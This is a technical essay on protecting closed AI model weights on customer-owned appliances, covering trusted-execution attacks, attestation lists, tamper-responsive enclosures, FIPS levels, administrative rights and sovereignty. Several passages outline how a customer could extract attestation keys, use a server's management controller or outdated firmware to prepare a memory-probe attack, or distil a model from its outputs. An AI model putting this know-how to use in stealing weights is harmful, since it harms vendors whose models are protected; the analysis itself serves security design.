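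Many buyers choose trusted execution environments (TEEs) because they don't trust whoever runs the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the technology as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is only partial if whoever runs the chip can defeat it with a soldering iron. KU Leuven adds that even a cloud is exposed to its maintenance staff and to state surveillance.

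Both positions are defensible, and they lead to the same conclusion for locked delivery. Intel and AMD say clearly that their processors do not withstand physical attack. A vendor that relies on those processors in a customer's building is using them outside their makers' stated conditions, so it has to provide the physical protection itself or accept the risk.

Blockchain projects had already used TEEs on machines whose operators were anonymous and could profit by cheating, and they often required little more than valid attestation to admit a machine. According to the essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had further controls on who could operate a machine or added them afterwards. An AI vendor is better placed because it knows its customers' names and has contracts with them. But an attacker also stands to gain more from a vendor, and the networks'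 reaction suggests that people with money at stake found the attacks credible.

### What the attacks imply for today's appliances

Everything in this part is inference, since no public test covers these products.

The server that Google certified for Gemini at connected sites has fifth-generation Xeon processors and DDR5 memory on plug-in modules. TEE.fail recovered an attestation key on the same combination of hardware. Google's regular check on that server also relies on Intel's certificates, and TEE.fail attacked the per-machine key at the root of that certificate system. The server therefore seems to meet the hardware conditions for the attack.

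The other condition was control of the operating system, where Google has an advantage over the blockchain networks. Its technician installs the software, Google manages it, and the heartbeat also covers the software that hosts the confidential virtual machines. A customer who altered that software on the Gemini server would risk failing the heartbeat check. A customer could instead buy an identical server, control everything on it, and take its attestation key. Evidence signed with that key would be useful only if Google's service accepts any genuine Xeon, rather than only the machine it installed. Google could use the service tags it collects to tell machines apart, but it has not published whether it does.

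The attacker would also need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the service that releases their key, so theft is harder than the price of the interposer suggests. Gemini's protection on this server may therefore depend on details that Google has kept private, such as how it ties a key to a machine.

The risk is somewhat different for servers with AMD processors, such as the one in NVIDIA's validated installation. TEE.fail did not obtain an AMD attestation key, but Shen and Qin cite older physical attacks that reached the equivalent secrets in AMD's first three Zen generations by disturbing the chip's power supply.

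Claude in AWS AI Factories depends partly on Nitro, Amazon's security hardware, for which there is no comparable attack research. According to the essay from Ritual, Nitro does not encrypt memory and so offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. The essay describes the Nitro that cloud customers use and predates Nitro v7, the version Amazon offers for AI Factories. It is not established whether v7 encrypts main memory or how it would respond to a probe. If the essay's description also holds for v7, a customer who opened the cabinet would be in the same position as that insider and would not need to work around encryption.

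None of the published attacks reads the memory inside a GPU package, where the weights stay while the model runs. The practical danger for today's appliances comes at start-up, when a machine must prove what it is before it receives the key.

### Approved machines and location checks

Standard attestation doesn't show where a machine is. According to the essay, a person can start Google's published cloud firmware on a machine at home and produce evidence that looks exactly like evidence from a Google data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a key service accept only listed processors known to be in secure places, or require proof that the machine is in a secure data centre.

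*TEE Anchor* implements the list of approved processors with signed certificates. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation evidence or in the maker's certificates. The organisation that owns the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the evidence matches one of them. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. It also catches evidence forged with a stolen attestation key, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, and that processor isn't on the list.

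Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a server's owner signs a statement about the machine. The essay, written earlier in 2026, says that the tools for this scheme hadn't shipped, but *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel included them in its attestation software by September. AMD offers registered cloud providers a special signing key that shows a machine is theirs. On Milan processors that key is no stronger than the ordinary one, because AMD delivers it through a channel protected by the chip's own key.

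Location checks try to tie the evidence to a building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links the protected machine's report to a TPM, a security chip on the host whose key the cloud provider has certified. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate effort by blockchain projects, sends people to check whether particular processors are at a particular provider and records the results in a shared registry.

These measures are useful for a cloud customer because the attacker can't physically reach the approved machine. With an appliance, the attacker has the machine. The results below are inferences from how the schemes work.

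| What the attacker does | A list of approved machines | A location check |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an attestation key from a spare server | Blocks it, because the spare isn't on the list | Blocks it, if the check covers every request for a key |
| Steals the appliance and runs it elsewhere | Doesn't help, because the stolen machine is on the list | Blocks it |
| Attacks the appliance where the vendor installed it | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

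The last row matters most for a vendor that distrusts its customer. The customer's appliance must be on the list to receive the model, so evidence forged with a key taken from it would carry the approved identifier and pass. *TEE Anchor* excludes this case. It assumes that attackers can't physically reach the approved machines, and it makes the organisation that owns them responsible for guarding them. In locked delivery, that organisation is the adversary, so a signed statement that the customer controls the machine would be accurate but wouldn't protect the vendor.

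A vendor should still keep a list of approved appliances. The list forces an attacker to work on one particular machine that the vendor knows about, where a mistake could destroy the only approved key. Without it, the attacker might be able to use a key from any compatible server. The list also lets the vendor withdraw approval from a single appliance without waiting for Intel or AMD to revoke anything. However, an attacker can practise on spare servers and then attack the approved one once, and withdrawing approval doesn't recover a model that has already been extracted.

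A visit from a witness has the same weakness, since it shows only that the machine was intact that day. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has also specified a level with continuous monitoring, which would better suit a machine in a customer's building, but it had not deployed that level when the essay was written in 2026.

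## Seals, sensors and enclosures that erase secrets

The 2025 attacks on server memory all began with someone opening the case, which a processor's memory encryption does not detect. A vendor that wants the machine to react has to build that into the case. Makers of cryptographic hardware have done this for decades with small devices that store keys. A server full of GPUs is much harder to protect this way, although one company says its Gemini server already shuts itself down when someone interferes with it.

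### Evidence and response

A tamper-evident case shows afterwards that someone opened it, while a tamper-responsive case erases its secrets during the attempt. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys both approaches for AI chips and suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit the machines and misuse does not have to be stopped at once. Tamper evidence is a poor fit for protecting model weights, because a thief needs only one copy and the vendor can't get it back. Still, a broken seal would help the vendor in court, and the risk of having to explain one might deter a technician acting alone.

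A seal is typically a numbered sticker or tag across a seam. Breaking it triggers nothing, so it is useful only if somebody inspects it. Petrie and Aarne note that nuclear material monitoring combines seals with round-the-clock cameras, and that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. On customer premises, the customer owns the cameras and employs the guards, so the vendor would have to send its own inspector.

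A case-opening switch changes state when someone removes a cover. The designer chooses the response, such as logging the event, shutting down the device or erasing a key. The switch detects only the removal of the cover, so drilling through the side of the case won't trigger it.

A conductive mesh can detect drilling. It is a fine, winding conductor embedded throughout the enclosure wall, and a circuit constantly measures its resistance or capacitance. If a drill cuts or bridges the conductor, the reading changes and the circuit can respond within milliseconds, usually by erasing keys. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect, though its developers have tested their prototype only with metal probes.

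Voltage and temperature sensors detect attacks that leave the wall intact. If an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply just as the chip checks its firmware's signature, the chip may accept firmware that it should reject. Chilling memory makes its contents last longer after the power goes off. A sensor that detects an abnormal voltage or temperature can trigger the same erasure as the mesh. Petrie and Aarne also suggest sensors for radiation and laser light. They recommend several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling one.

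These sensors need a battery because an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging the machine. An alternative is to derive the key from the enclosure itself. A circuit measures tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure's mesh and computes a key from them, so damaging the mesh prevents the key from being recreated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this as protection that needs no battery. But computing the key may take seconds, and damaging the mesh doesn't remove a key already in a running chip. An appliance that runs for months would therefore also need active sensors, and the enclosure key would mainly protect it in transit or storage.

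### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that hold keys and encrypt data with them. NIST, the agency that issues it, sets four rising levels of security in areas that include software, user roles and physical protection. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and a chart by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, summarise the physical requirements:

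| Level | What the maker must build | What happens when someone breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with an ordinary protective coating | Nothing |
| 2 | Also an opaque covering and tamper evidence | The attempt leaves a visible trace |
| 3 | Also a strong enclosure or coating, numbered seals, resistance to probing through openings, and detection at removable covers and doors | Opening a cover or door erases unprotected keys immediately |
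| 4 | Also detection across the whole enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults | Breaking through at any point erases unprotected keys |

Levels 3 and 4 also cover abnormal voltage and temperature. At Level 3, the maker can either build in circuits that respond to such conditions or have a laboratory show that the module stays secure under them, while Level 4 requires the circuits.

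Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes Level 4 as the only level for places where nobody can guarantee physical security. Utimaco sells Level 4 equipment, but the standard's requirements support its claim. A Level 3 device only has to react to tampering at its covers and doors, so an owner who can drill into it in private is a much greater threat to it than to a Level 4 device.

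A certificate covers only the module, and the maker defines the module's boundary. IBM's security policy for its 4770 key module, for example, defines the module as a single plug-in card, which leaves the surrounding mainframe outside the boundary. DataLocker lists eight of its data-storage products at Level 3 of the standard's previous version, FIPS 140-2. Plugging such a device into a computer does not make the computer more secure.

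The same applies to the Dell server that Google certifies for Gemini. Its drives have FIPS certification, at a level that Google Cloud does not state, but Google's parts list mentions no such certification for the chassis, processors or GPUs. "Google-certified hardware" means only a configuration that Google has approved. Certified drives might reasonably satisfy a customer's auditor, who is worried about lost disks, but they give a vendor that distrusts its customer no assurance about a running machine.

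### The sealed modules that guard bank keys

A hardware security module is a small sealed computer that stores keys and does the calculations that need them. When a bank customer types a PIN, the bank's computer sends the encrypted PIN to the module, which checks it internally and returns only the result. The bank's administrators can use the keys through the module but never see them in readable form. Vendors would like to protect model weights in the same way.

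IBM's 4770 is one of the most heavily protected cryptographic cards. Its sensors are active from the moment IBM makes it, and if they detect tampering, the card destroys its secrets and stops working permanently. IBM's *A Synopsis of z Systems Crypto Hardware* states that its cards monitor for probes pushing through the enclosure, manipulated power, radiation and abnormal temperatures.

The card can erase its secrets quickly because it holds very few of them. In one operating mode, it stores most secrets outside the card, encrypted under a wrapping key that stays inside. Destroying this short key makes those secrets unreadable, just as destroying a model's key makes the encrypted model unreadable.

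The sensors can also trigger by accident. IBM ships the card in an insulated box with gel packs and warns that temperatures outside −34 to +60 °C in transit can permanently disable it. In storage, the lower limit is +1 °C. There is also an air pressure limit, equivalent to an altitude of 16,400 feet. A bank can afford to replace a card disabled by cold in transit, but losing a server with eight data-centre GPUs that way would cost far more.

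Public evidence suggests that these modules resist attack well. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in 2025 with the top FIPS rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They found no public break of any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM module. That record is much better than that of Intel's and AMD's protected memory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the modules' makers publish little about their defences, which leaves outsiders less to work with. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost that is hard to estimate.

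Certificates also expire. NIST's *Certificate #4079* rates the 4770's predecessor, the IBM 4769, at Level 4 overall, but NIST has moved the certificate to its historical list because it is retiring FIPS 140-2, not because anyone broke the card. A vendor that specifies "Level 4" in a contract should say which version of the standard it means.

An appliance could include such a module to guard the model key, but the protection would end when the module released the key to the confidential virtual machine. A bank's module never has to release its key, because it performs the operations that use the key itself. To protect the weights in the same way, the module would have to run the entire model.

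### What Cirrascale claims for its Gemini server

The most specific public claim about tamper response in an AI appliance comes from Dave Driggers, chief executive of Cirrascale. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Driggers said that Gemini stays in volatile memory and that "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone". Driggers added that anything "against confidential compute" shuts the machine down and leaves a marker recording the violation. The machine must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

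Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) similarly reports that the model is in memory, not on a hard drive, and that the machine turns itself off after any intrusion. Both articles rely on the company's account. Cirrascale's product page describes connected and air-gapped Gemini but mentions neither volatile memory nor tamper response. Nobody has published an independent test.

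Cirrascale and Google's connected product both use a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, although the configurations may differ. Google's parts list sets aside six large drives for the confidential virtual machines' data. This seems to contradict Driggers, but Google does not say whether the weights are part of that data.

Both accounts are consistent with the usual arrangement for locked delivery, in which the drives hold an encrypted file and the key and readable weights exist only in memory. On this reading, "the model is gone" is true of the readable model.

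The server more likely keeps an encrypted copy of the weights on its drives than downloads them each time it starts. Downloading could work for a connected machine, but an air-gapped server would have nothing to load after a power cut. Driggers described only two ways of delivering a new version of Gemini, a brief private connection to Google or replacing the whole server, and replacing the server after every power cut would be impractical. The key to an encrypted copy would have to survive the power cut somewhere on the site, or somebody would have to bring it.

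It is less clear what counts as a violation. If "against confidential compute" means altered software or a GPU in the wrong mode, the machine could detect it through attestation, without a sensor in the case. The marker might be a record that blocks the next key release, or the loss of a credential that only the supplier can restore. Driggers did not mention a mesh, a case switch or a battery, and Google's parts list for its own version includes none of them. Dell says that models and data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory, but that does not describe a response to intrusion.

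This mechanism would stop the site administrator more reliably than any other adversary, because most of an administrator's options change something the machine measures. It would not stop a passive memory probe, which attestation does not reveal. If the customer fitted the probe before the supplier installed Gemini, even a case switch would not help unless it had been armed since the factory, as IBM's sensors are.

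The return requirement may be the most useful part of the claim, because shutting down clears the readable weights but not the chips' identity keys. A customer who kept the machine could try to extract those keys and use them to request the model again. If the marker also makes the supplier withdraw its approval, such requests will fail.

### Why a GPU server is harder to seal than a key module

The biggest obstacle is heat. IBM's card uses at most 23.44 watts, little enough for the heat to escape through the wall of a sealed package while air flows over the outside. The Gemini server has six 2,800-watt power supplies. Some are spares, but even if half are, the other three can deliver 8,400 watts, about 360 times the card's maximum.

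The airflow needed to remove heat P is

V = P / (c × ΔT)

where c is the heat that a cubic metre of air absorbs per degree, about 1,200 joules, and ΔT is how much the air warms up. If the air warms by 20 °C, the card needs about one litre of air per second and the server about 350. A sealed box cannot pass that much air, and the openings that let it through also let in a probe.

Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to cool a chip inside a sealed enclosure. Air could pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path into the case, while radio sensors check that nobody has changed the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, the coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. The enclosure could also fit between the chip and its cooler, but it would then have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. These are design ideas,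 and they get harder to carry out as chips get hotter. NVIDIA's B200 already gives off up to 1,200 watts.

Repairs are a problem too. Ideally nobody opens a sealed enclosure again, but parts in servers fail regularly. If each GPU has a chance p of failing in a year, the chance that at least one of n GPUs fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each GPU had, for illustration, a 5 per cent chance of breaking, the chance that at least one would break is about 34 per cent for a server with eight GPUs and 97.5 per cent for a rack with 72. A maker could include spare GPUs and keep the system running without the broken ones, as solid-state drives do with worn-out memory. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks than in Google's grids of its own TPU chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

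Drives, fans and power supplies also fail, but a designer can leave them outside the sealed part because they need not handle readable weights. Main memory is harder to place because technicians replace faulty plug-in modules, but the 2025 attackers attached their probes to the memory bus. Under Google's terms for connected sites, the customer maintains the hardware, so the customer's technicians have a legitimate reason to open the case. A vendor that wanted a tamper response would have to take over that work or have the server sent back whenever a memory module failed.

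Erasing the secrets is also harder. A key module only has to destroy a short key, whereas the Gemini server's Hopper GPUs hold the model's weights unencrypted. Petrie and Aarne put the memory speed of an H100 at about 3 TB per second. At that speed, overwriting the 141 GB in one H200 would take about 47 milliseconds, and the GPU would have to keep working throughout. Cutting the power is simpler, but data takes a moment to fade from memory. Either way, the sensors have to react well before a tool reaches the chip.

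A bigger enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to search for the weakest spot, including the places where power and network cables have to cross the wall. One successful breach exposes every GPU inside.

### Proposals for sealing AI chips

Much of the design work comes from people who want to regulate AI. They want companies or countries to be able to prove how they use their AI chips, which requires hardware that its owner can't secretly alter. A vendor of locked models needs the same kind of hardware. A 2024 memo on the website of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, proposed an active mesh of the kind used in FIPS-certified modules, with a tamper response that disables the chip.

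*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a small group of them, in an enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. Tampering would wipe the secrets on both, including the private identity key that signs the chip's statements. A simple shutdown would leave that key in place. The response could optionally also blow microscopic fuses throughout the AI chip, ruining it.

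Petrie and Aarne list other ways to destroy a chip:

- Charged capacitors could send too high a voltage through it. A maker could add these to existing hardware.
- One-time switches called antifuses, built in during manufacture, could permanently change its circuits.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could melt its surface.

Destroying the chip matters more to regulators than to model vendors, because regulators need to stop the owner from using it at all. A vendor only needs to erase the weights and the keys needed to fetch them again. It might well prefer a response that leaves the hardware repairable, because sensors can easily trigger by accident.

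Some people have moved beyond design. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described tests of using commercially available products to make a GPU destroy itself, and its abstract presents the approach as ready to deploy. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. Its stated goal, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h, is to prevent "nanometer modifications" at the chip. Neither source shows that an enclosure works on a full-power server over years of use.

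The size of an enclosure affects how strong it is and how soon it could be ready. An enclosure around one chip forces an attacker to use advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts at microscopic scale. But the chip maker would have to build it in, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such changes to all the leading designs would take one to four years. An enclosure around a tray or rack needs less help from the chip maker, so it could be ready sooner, but it is easier to break into. Petrie and Aarne recommend using both, so that an attacker who gets into the rack still has little room to bring tools up to the chip.

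Gekker and colleagues' proposed secure weight module would have to solve all of these problems, since it would do all the model's computing behind a single sealed boundary. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for something close to it, with accelerators that decrypt data only inside the chip and protect the model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. It also calls for shielded racks built to a US National Security Agency specification. The shielding contains the equipment's radio signals, but it doesn't erase anything when someone opens the door.

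A vendor could also look for signs of tampering without using a seal. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that attackers with physical access may be able to extract a GPU's keys, which would let another machine impersonate it. Their method of fingerprinting individual GPUs re-identified up to 100 per cent of them in small tests. A vendor might use such a method to notice that a customer had swapped a GPU, but it would not detect a probe on the memory next to the original GPU.

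### Models built into the silicon

A maker can build a model's weights into the chip instead of guarding them in memory. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) discusses Taalas, which makes a separate chip for each model and reaches about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. The paper compares this approach with encryption as a way of protecting weights.

It would remove several weak points in today's appliances. The customer would have no weights file to copy from a drive, and the vendor would have no decryption key to release at start-up. The weights would not cross the memory bus either, so a probe there would capture only the data the model was working on.

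But the weights would still be in the customer's building as physical structures. A laboratory could try to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it and work out the weights from the images. No one has established how hard this would be for a large model. The laboratory could work on a switched-off chip with no deadline, and practise on several if the vendor had sold the same chip to many customers.

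A tamper response couldn't erase such a model, because there is no key or memory to clear. It would have to destroy the chip physically, perhaps with nanothermite. A stolen chip would also run for whoever had it, unless the maker added a separate lock that checked for permission. The vendor would have to replace the hardware to deliver a new version, and to withdraw an old one it would need the customer to return the chips.

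## Who administers the machine and what the vendor can see

Seals and sensors deal with people who break into the case, but other people need access to do their jobs. Somebody must install, update and repair the appliance, and sometimes turn it off. Each of these jobs gives whoever does it some power over the model. In an ordinary company one IT department does them all, but in locked delivery the vendor wants to keep some of them away from the customer.

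### Seven rights that usually come together

Administering a server normally includes seven rights:

- Installing software means choosing what runs next to the model.
- Root access, the highest privilege on an operating system, opens every ordinary file and setting on the machine.
- The management controller can restart the server or load a different operating system without anyone logging in to the current one.
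- Whoever approves updates decides how long a known flaw stays open.
- Replacing parts is a legitimate reason to open the case.
- Logs show who uses the model and how heavily.
- Switching the model off is the vendor's way of enforcing a contract.

| Right | Gemini on a connected Dell server | Gemini on Google's air-gapped racks | Claude in AWS AI Factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing software | Google, starting with its technician's visit | The infrastructure operator, which may be Google, a partner or both | AWS |
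| Root access | The customer before the visit; presumably Google afterwards | Presumably the infrastructure operator | Nobody can log in to the hosts, according to AWS |
| Management controller | The customer before the visit; not published afterwards | Presumably the infrastructure operator | Not published; AWS operates all the infrastructure |
| Approving updates | Google for its own software; not published for Dell's firmware | The infrastructure operator | AWS |
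| Replacing parts | The customer, with Dell's repair service | The infrastructure operator | AWS |
| Reading logs | The customer, in its Google Cloud account | The operator for security logs; the customer's platform administrators for their own | The customer for its own accounts; AWS for the infrastructure |
| Switching the model off | Google remotely; the customer at the plug | The operator; Google only if it is the operator | AWS; the customer at the plug |

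### Google's technician and the customer's server

Until Google's technician arrives, the customer has full administrative control of the connected server. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* tells the customer to install Ubuntu Linux on the machine, run Google's validation program as root, and give the program the management controller's user name and password. The program takes up to 15 minutes to produce a report and a data file, which the customer sends to Google. This check is good for catching a wrong network card, but it gives poor evidence against a dishonest customer because anyone with root access can edit the file before sending it.

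The customer also sends Google the Physical Security Identifier of each data drive, a code printed on the drive's label that resets a self-encrypting drive to its factory state. Google presumably uses the codes to take over the drives and wipe any data left on them. After the checks, Google replaces Ubuntu with its own software. Google Cloud does not state who can log in as root from then on, but the customer probably cannot, since Google manages the software.

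From then on the customer controls the building and the network, and Google controls what runs. The customer has to open its firewall to a few Google addresses. One entry covers management, attestation, model downloads and a "recitation check service", which all use the same addresses and port. In practice, the customer can't refuse Google's changes and keep the model, because a simple firewall rule that blocked Google's management traffic would also block attestation, and Gemini would shut down half an hour later.

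The same entry suggests that Gemini reaches the server over the network. In Google's cloud services, "recitation" means answers that repeat existing text, such as a copyrighted article. Google Cloud does not explain what the recitation check on this server sends outside the building. Google says the customer's data stays on the local network, so the check may send only fingerprints of passages, but a customer with strict confidentiality rules should ask.

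Repairs complicate this division because they give people who do not work for Google a reason to open the case. Dell's technicians have one as well as the customer's, because the order list for the server includes three years of next-business-day visits from Dell. The list also includes Dell's Secured Component Verification, a factory-signed inventory that lets an owner check whether the parts in a server are the ones that left the factory. Google could use it to notice a swapped part, but not an interposer, which can sit between two original parts and has no serial number. Google has not said publicly whether its technician returns after a repair.

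### The operator of an air-gapped site

Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes an infrastructure operator and a platform administrator. The infrastructure operator sets up the hardware, installs upgrades and patches, and watches the security alerts. The platform administrator works for the customer and decides which staff may use the system, how much capacity each project gets and who may see the logs. The infrastructure operator is the site administrator from the earlier ladder of adversaries, who controls the software around the model.

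The protection of Gemini therefore depends on who operates the hardware. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google, a trusted partner or both can operate it, and customers can specify the operators' citizenship and security clearance. Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model* for marketplace software also lists the operator separately from Google and leaves some of the operator's duties to the contract. If Google employees run the racks, Google is in roughly the same position as AWS in an AI Factory. If a national defence contractor runs them for its own government, Google has given host-level control to a company that may be more loyal to the customer than to Google.

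Google cannot remotely check on the operator of its air-gapped racks. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes the system as built to stay disconnected "in perpetuity". Confidential computing should still hide the model weights from an operator with root access. However, the operator also installs the reference data for the local attestation check, so a separate party needs to control that check.

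Google does not try to keep administrative rights over its rugged air-gapped appliance, a portable case whose listed services do not include Gemini. Under Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model* for the appliance, the customer holds credentials for the operating system on the bare servers and must install updates itself. Google promises a "tamper resistant device" and asks the customer to restrict physical access. It also warns that the customer's own programs could change the operating system's settings, because no strong boundary separates the two. This arrangement is acceptable when everything on the machine belongs to the customer, but not when the machine holds a closed model.

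### What "zero operator access" promises

AWS keeps nearly all administrative rights over an AI Factory. In its answers to customers' questions, AWS states that only its own personnel may operate the infrastructure and services. The customer decides which accounts may use the factory and what each may do. AWS installs firmware updates while the machines keep running, so the customer doesn't need to schedule an interruption.

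A bank using this arrangement would worry if AWS's engineers could look at its data. AWS addresses this concern with "zero operator access", saying it has no mechanism for its personnel or systems to log in to the hosts, read the memory of a running virtual machine or read data on encrypted storage. This is a stronger claim than a promise not to look, because it concerns what the system allows. AWS (2026) says it has also written the restriction into its service terms, so a customer could sue over a breach.

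Nobody seems to have tested this claim for AI Factories, but NCC Group reviewed the design of Nitro, the underlying system, in 2023. It found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims about employees' access. That review covered administrative interfaces in AWS's own data centres, years before Nitro v7 and AI Factories.

For the weights, the important question is who counts as an operator, and AWS's version of the claim for AI Factory customers doesn't mention the customer's staff. Cornelißen found no published statement on who owns the weights in a factory, and none saying the customer may take them away.

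AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the engine that runs models for Bedrock. In this design, no operator "from AWS, the customer, or a model provider" can reach customer data, and signed attestation backs the services that handle the weights. AWS says an AI Factory uses Bedrock's "distributed inference engine", which is probably Mantle. If so, the software that holds Claude is verified by attestation before it runs, and no customer employee can log in to it.

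AWS has also long had the idea of protecting data from the customer itself. In April 2024, AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS had three goals for securing AI work, including keeping the infrastructure operator away from content such as model weights and letting customers "isolate AI data from themselves". Both goals were meant for customers that owned the weights and wanted to guard them from their own staff. In an AI Factory, Anthropic needs the same isolation whether or not the customer wants it.

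The remaining route for a customer without tools is its own software. A customer can rent virtual machines inside the factory and have root on each of them, so Nitro has to isolate those machines from the one that holds Claude. AWS's best evidence is for this isolation. It describes a Nitro Isolation Engine with a mathematical proof that information cannot pass between virtual machines without authorisation. Such a proof rules out whole classes of programming mistakes that testing can miss. However, it covers only the software it models, and AWS has not published whether every AI Factory includes the engine. The proof also does not cover attacks by someone with a probe on the circuit board.

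A customer of an AI Factory therefore has much less administrative control over the machine than the owner of a Dell server, but about the same physical access to the hardware.

### The management controller

A server's management controller has its own processor, memory, software and network port, and it runs whenever the server has mains power. Administrators use it to repair a machine whose operating system has failed. It lets them see the screen and type as if they were at the server, turn the power on and off, change start-up settings, replace firmware and start the machine from a disk image on their own laptop.

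A vendor can withhold the root password and still lose control of the host if the customer uses the server's management controller to start different software, which doesn't require logging in to the operating system. The controller on the Gemini server, Dell's iDRAC9, plugs into a separate switch on the customer's network, and Google Cloud says that machine management requires this connection. During installation, Google's software must also be able to reach the controller through the server's main network cards, but the customer may block that path afterwards. The customer knows the controller's password before the installation visit, and Google has not published who holds the account afterwards. Even if Google changes the password, someone with physical access to the server can usually reset the controller to its factory settings.

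Controllers also have security flaws. In March 2025 AMI, whose controller software several server makers use, fixed a flaw found by the security firm Eclypsium. It let anyone who could reach the controller over the network skip its login and take over the controller, and with it the server. By June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were already using. AMI's fix reached a server only after the server's maker had built it into a firmware update and the owner had installed the update. Some versions of Dell's iDRAC9 had a narrower flaw that let an attacker on the network open the remote screen without logging in. Dell fixed it with new firmware in 2021.

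For most companies the lesson is to install updates and keep the controller off the main network. Under locked delivery, however, the customer maintains the hardware and may also be the attacker, so it could leave old controller firmware in place on purpose. Intel's attestation evidence covers the processor and the protected virtual machine but not the controller's firmware, so the vendor would need another way to find out which version is installed.

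A thief who captured the controller couldn't simply read the weights, because it doesn't hold the processor's memory keys. By the time it started an altered operating system, the protected memory would be gone, and Google's check also covers the host's software. The controller would be more useful for preparing an attack. TEE.fail needed a modified operating system to steer the right data past its probe, and a controller is a convenient way to load one on a practice machine. The Gemini server's order list also includes a licence for Dell's Secure Enterprise Key Manager, which lets the controller fetch the keys of self-encrypting drives from a key server. If Google uses that feature, a captured controller could expose the drive keys, leaving only the separate encryption of the model file to protect the weights on those drives.

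### Vendor control and customer sovereignty

The vendor's rights are a risk for the customer. AWS divides the demands it hears from governments and regulated firms into data sovereignty, which includes where data stays and which operators can reach it, and operational sovereignty, which includes survivability and independence. Locked delivery does well on data sovereignty but conflicts with operational sovereignty, because the vendor's ability to shut down a stolen model also lets it shut down a model that a ministry is using.

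Cornelißen objects that with AWS AI Factories, someone other than the customer decides what happens if the terms of use change, a model is retired or a government bans its export. AWS and Anthropic are American companies, and the US CLOUD Act can oblige such companies to hand over data they control. How the Act applies to a machine whose operator says it cannot read the data is an open legal question. Cornelißen concludes that organisations for which continuity matters most need open models, which nobody can switch off.

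Google said in November 2026 that it plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of its cloud that local partner companies run, but gave no date. According to 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, which relays a report by Channel Insider, the local operator can run the system for up to 12 months with no connection to Google. In extreme cases the operator can also block updates. Google also lets customers or local partners hold the root encryption keys outside its infrastructure. In countries with strict rules, such as France, each deployment would still need approval.

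These rights would make it harder for a vendor to protect a locked model. Google's connected Dell server is allowed to go only half an hour without contact, far less than 12 months. Suppose researchers publish a flaw that exposes the weights while the local operator is refusing Google's updates for good political reasons. Google could neither repair the system nor stop it. Even if the operator had no wish to steal the weights, someone else could use the flaw to take them.

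Google may give Gemini different terms from the rest of the platform, but it has not published any such terms. It could keep the 12-month promise for storage and ordinary computing but require fresh permission more often for the model. Customers would notice the difference in a crisis, when they would most want the model. Or Google could trust the partner as it trusts its own staff. The hardware would be in the partner's data centres, as some of Cirrascale's Gemini servers are in its own, and the partner would risk its business if it broke that trust.

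As a compromise, the vendor could give the site a key that expires on a set date. The customer would know in advance how long it could keep running the model during a dispute, and the vendor would have to accept having no control until the key expired. The vendor would also need a clock that the customer can't turn back. Google's connected server gets the time from Google's time servers, but an air-gapped site has to supply its own, so the date check belongs in a sealed module with a battery-powered clock.

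### A customer who only asks questions

Distilling the model requires none of the rights over the machine described above. A customer who can only send prompts can still save every answer and use it to train another model.

A worked example shows the scale. Assume that an appliance produces 5,000 tokens a second when it serves many requests at once. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

5,000 × 86,400 = 432,000,000 tokens a day

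A day's output is roughly 1.7 GB at about four bytes of text per token, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A month's output is about 13 billion tokens.

That is a lot compared with published distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had transferred much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller open models by training them on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. At 5,000 tokens per example, a high estimate, the set would total 4 billion tokens, which the appliance could produce in a little over nine days.

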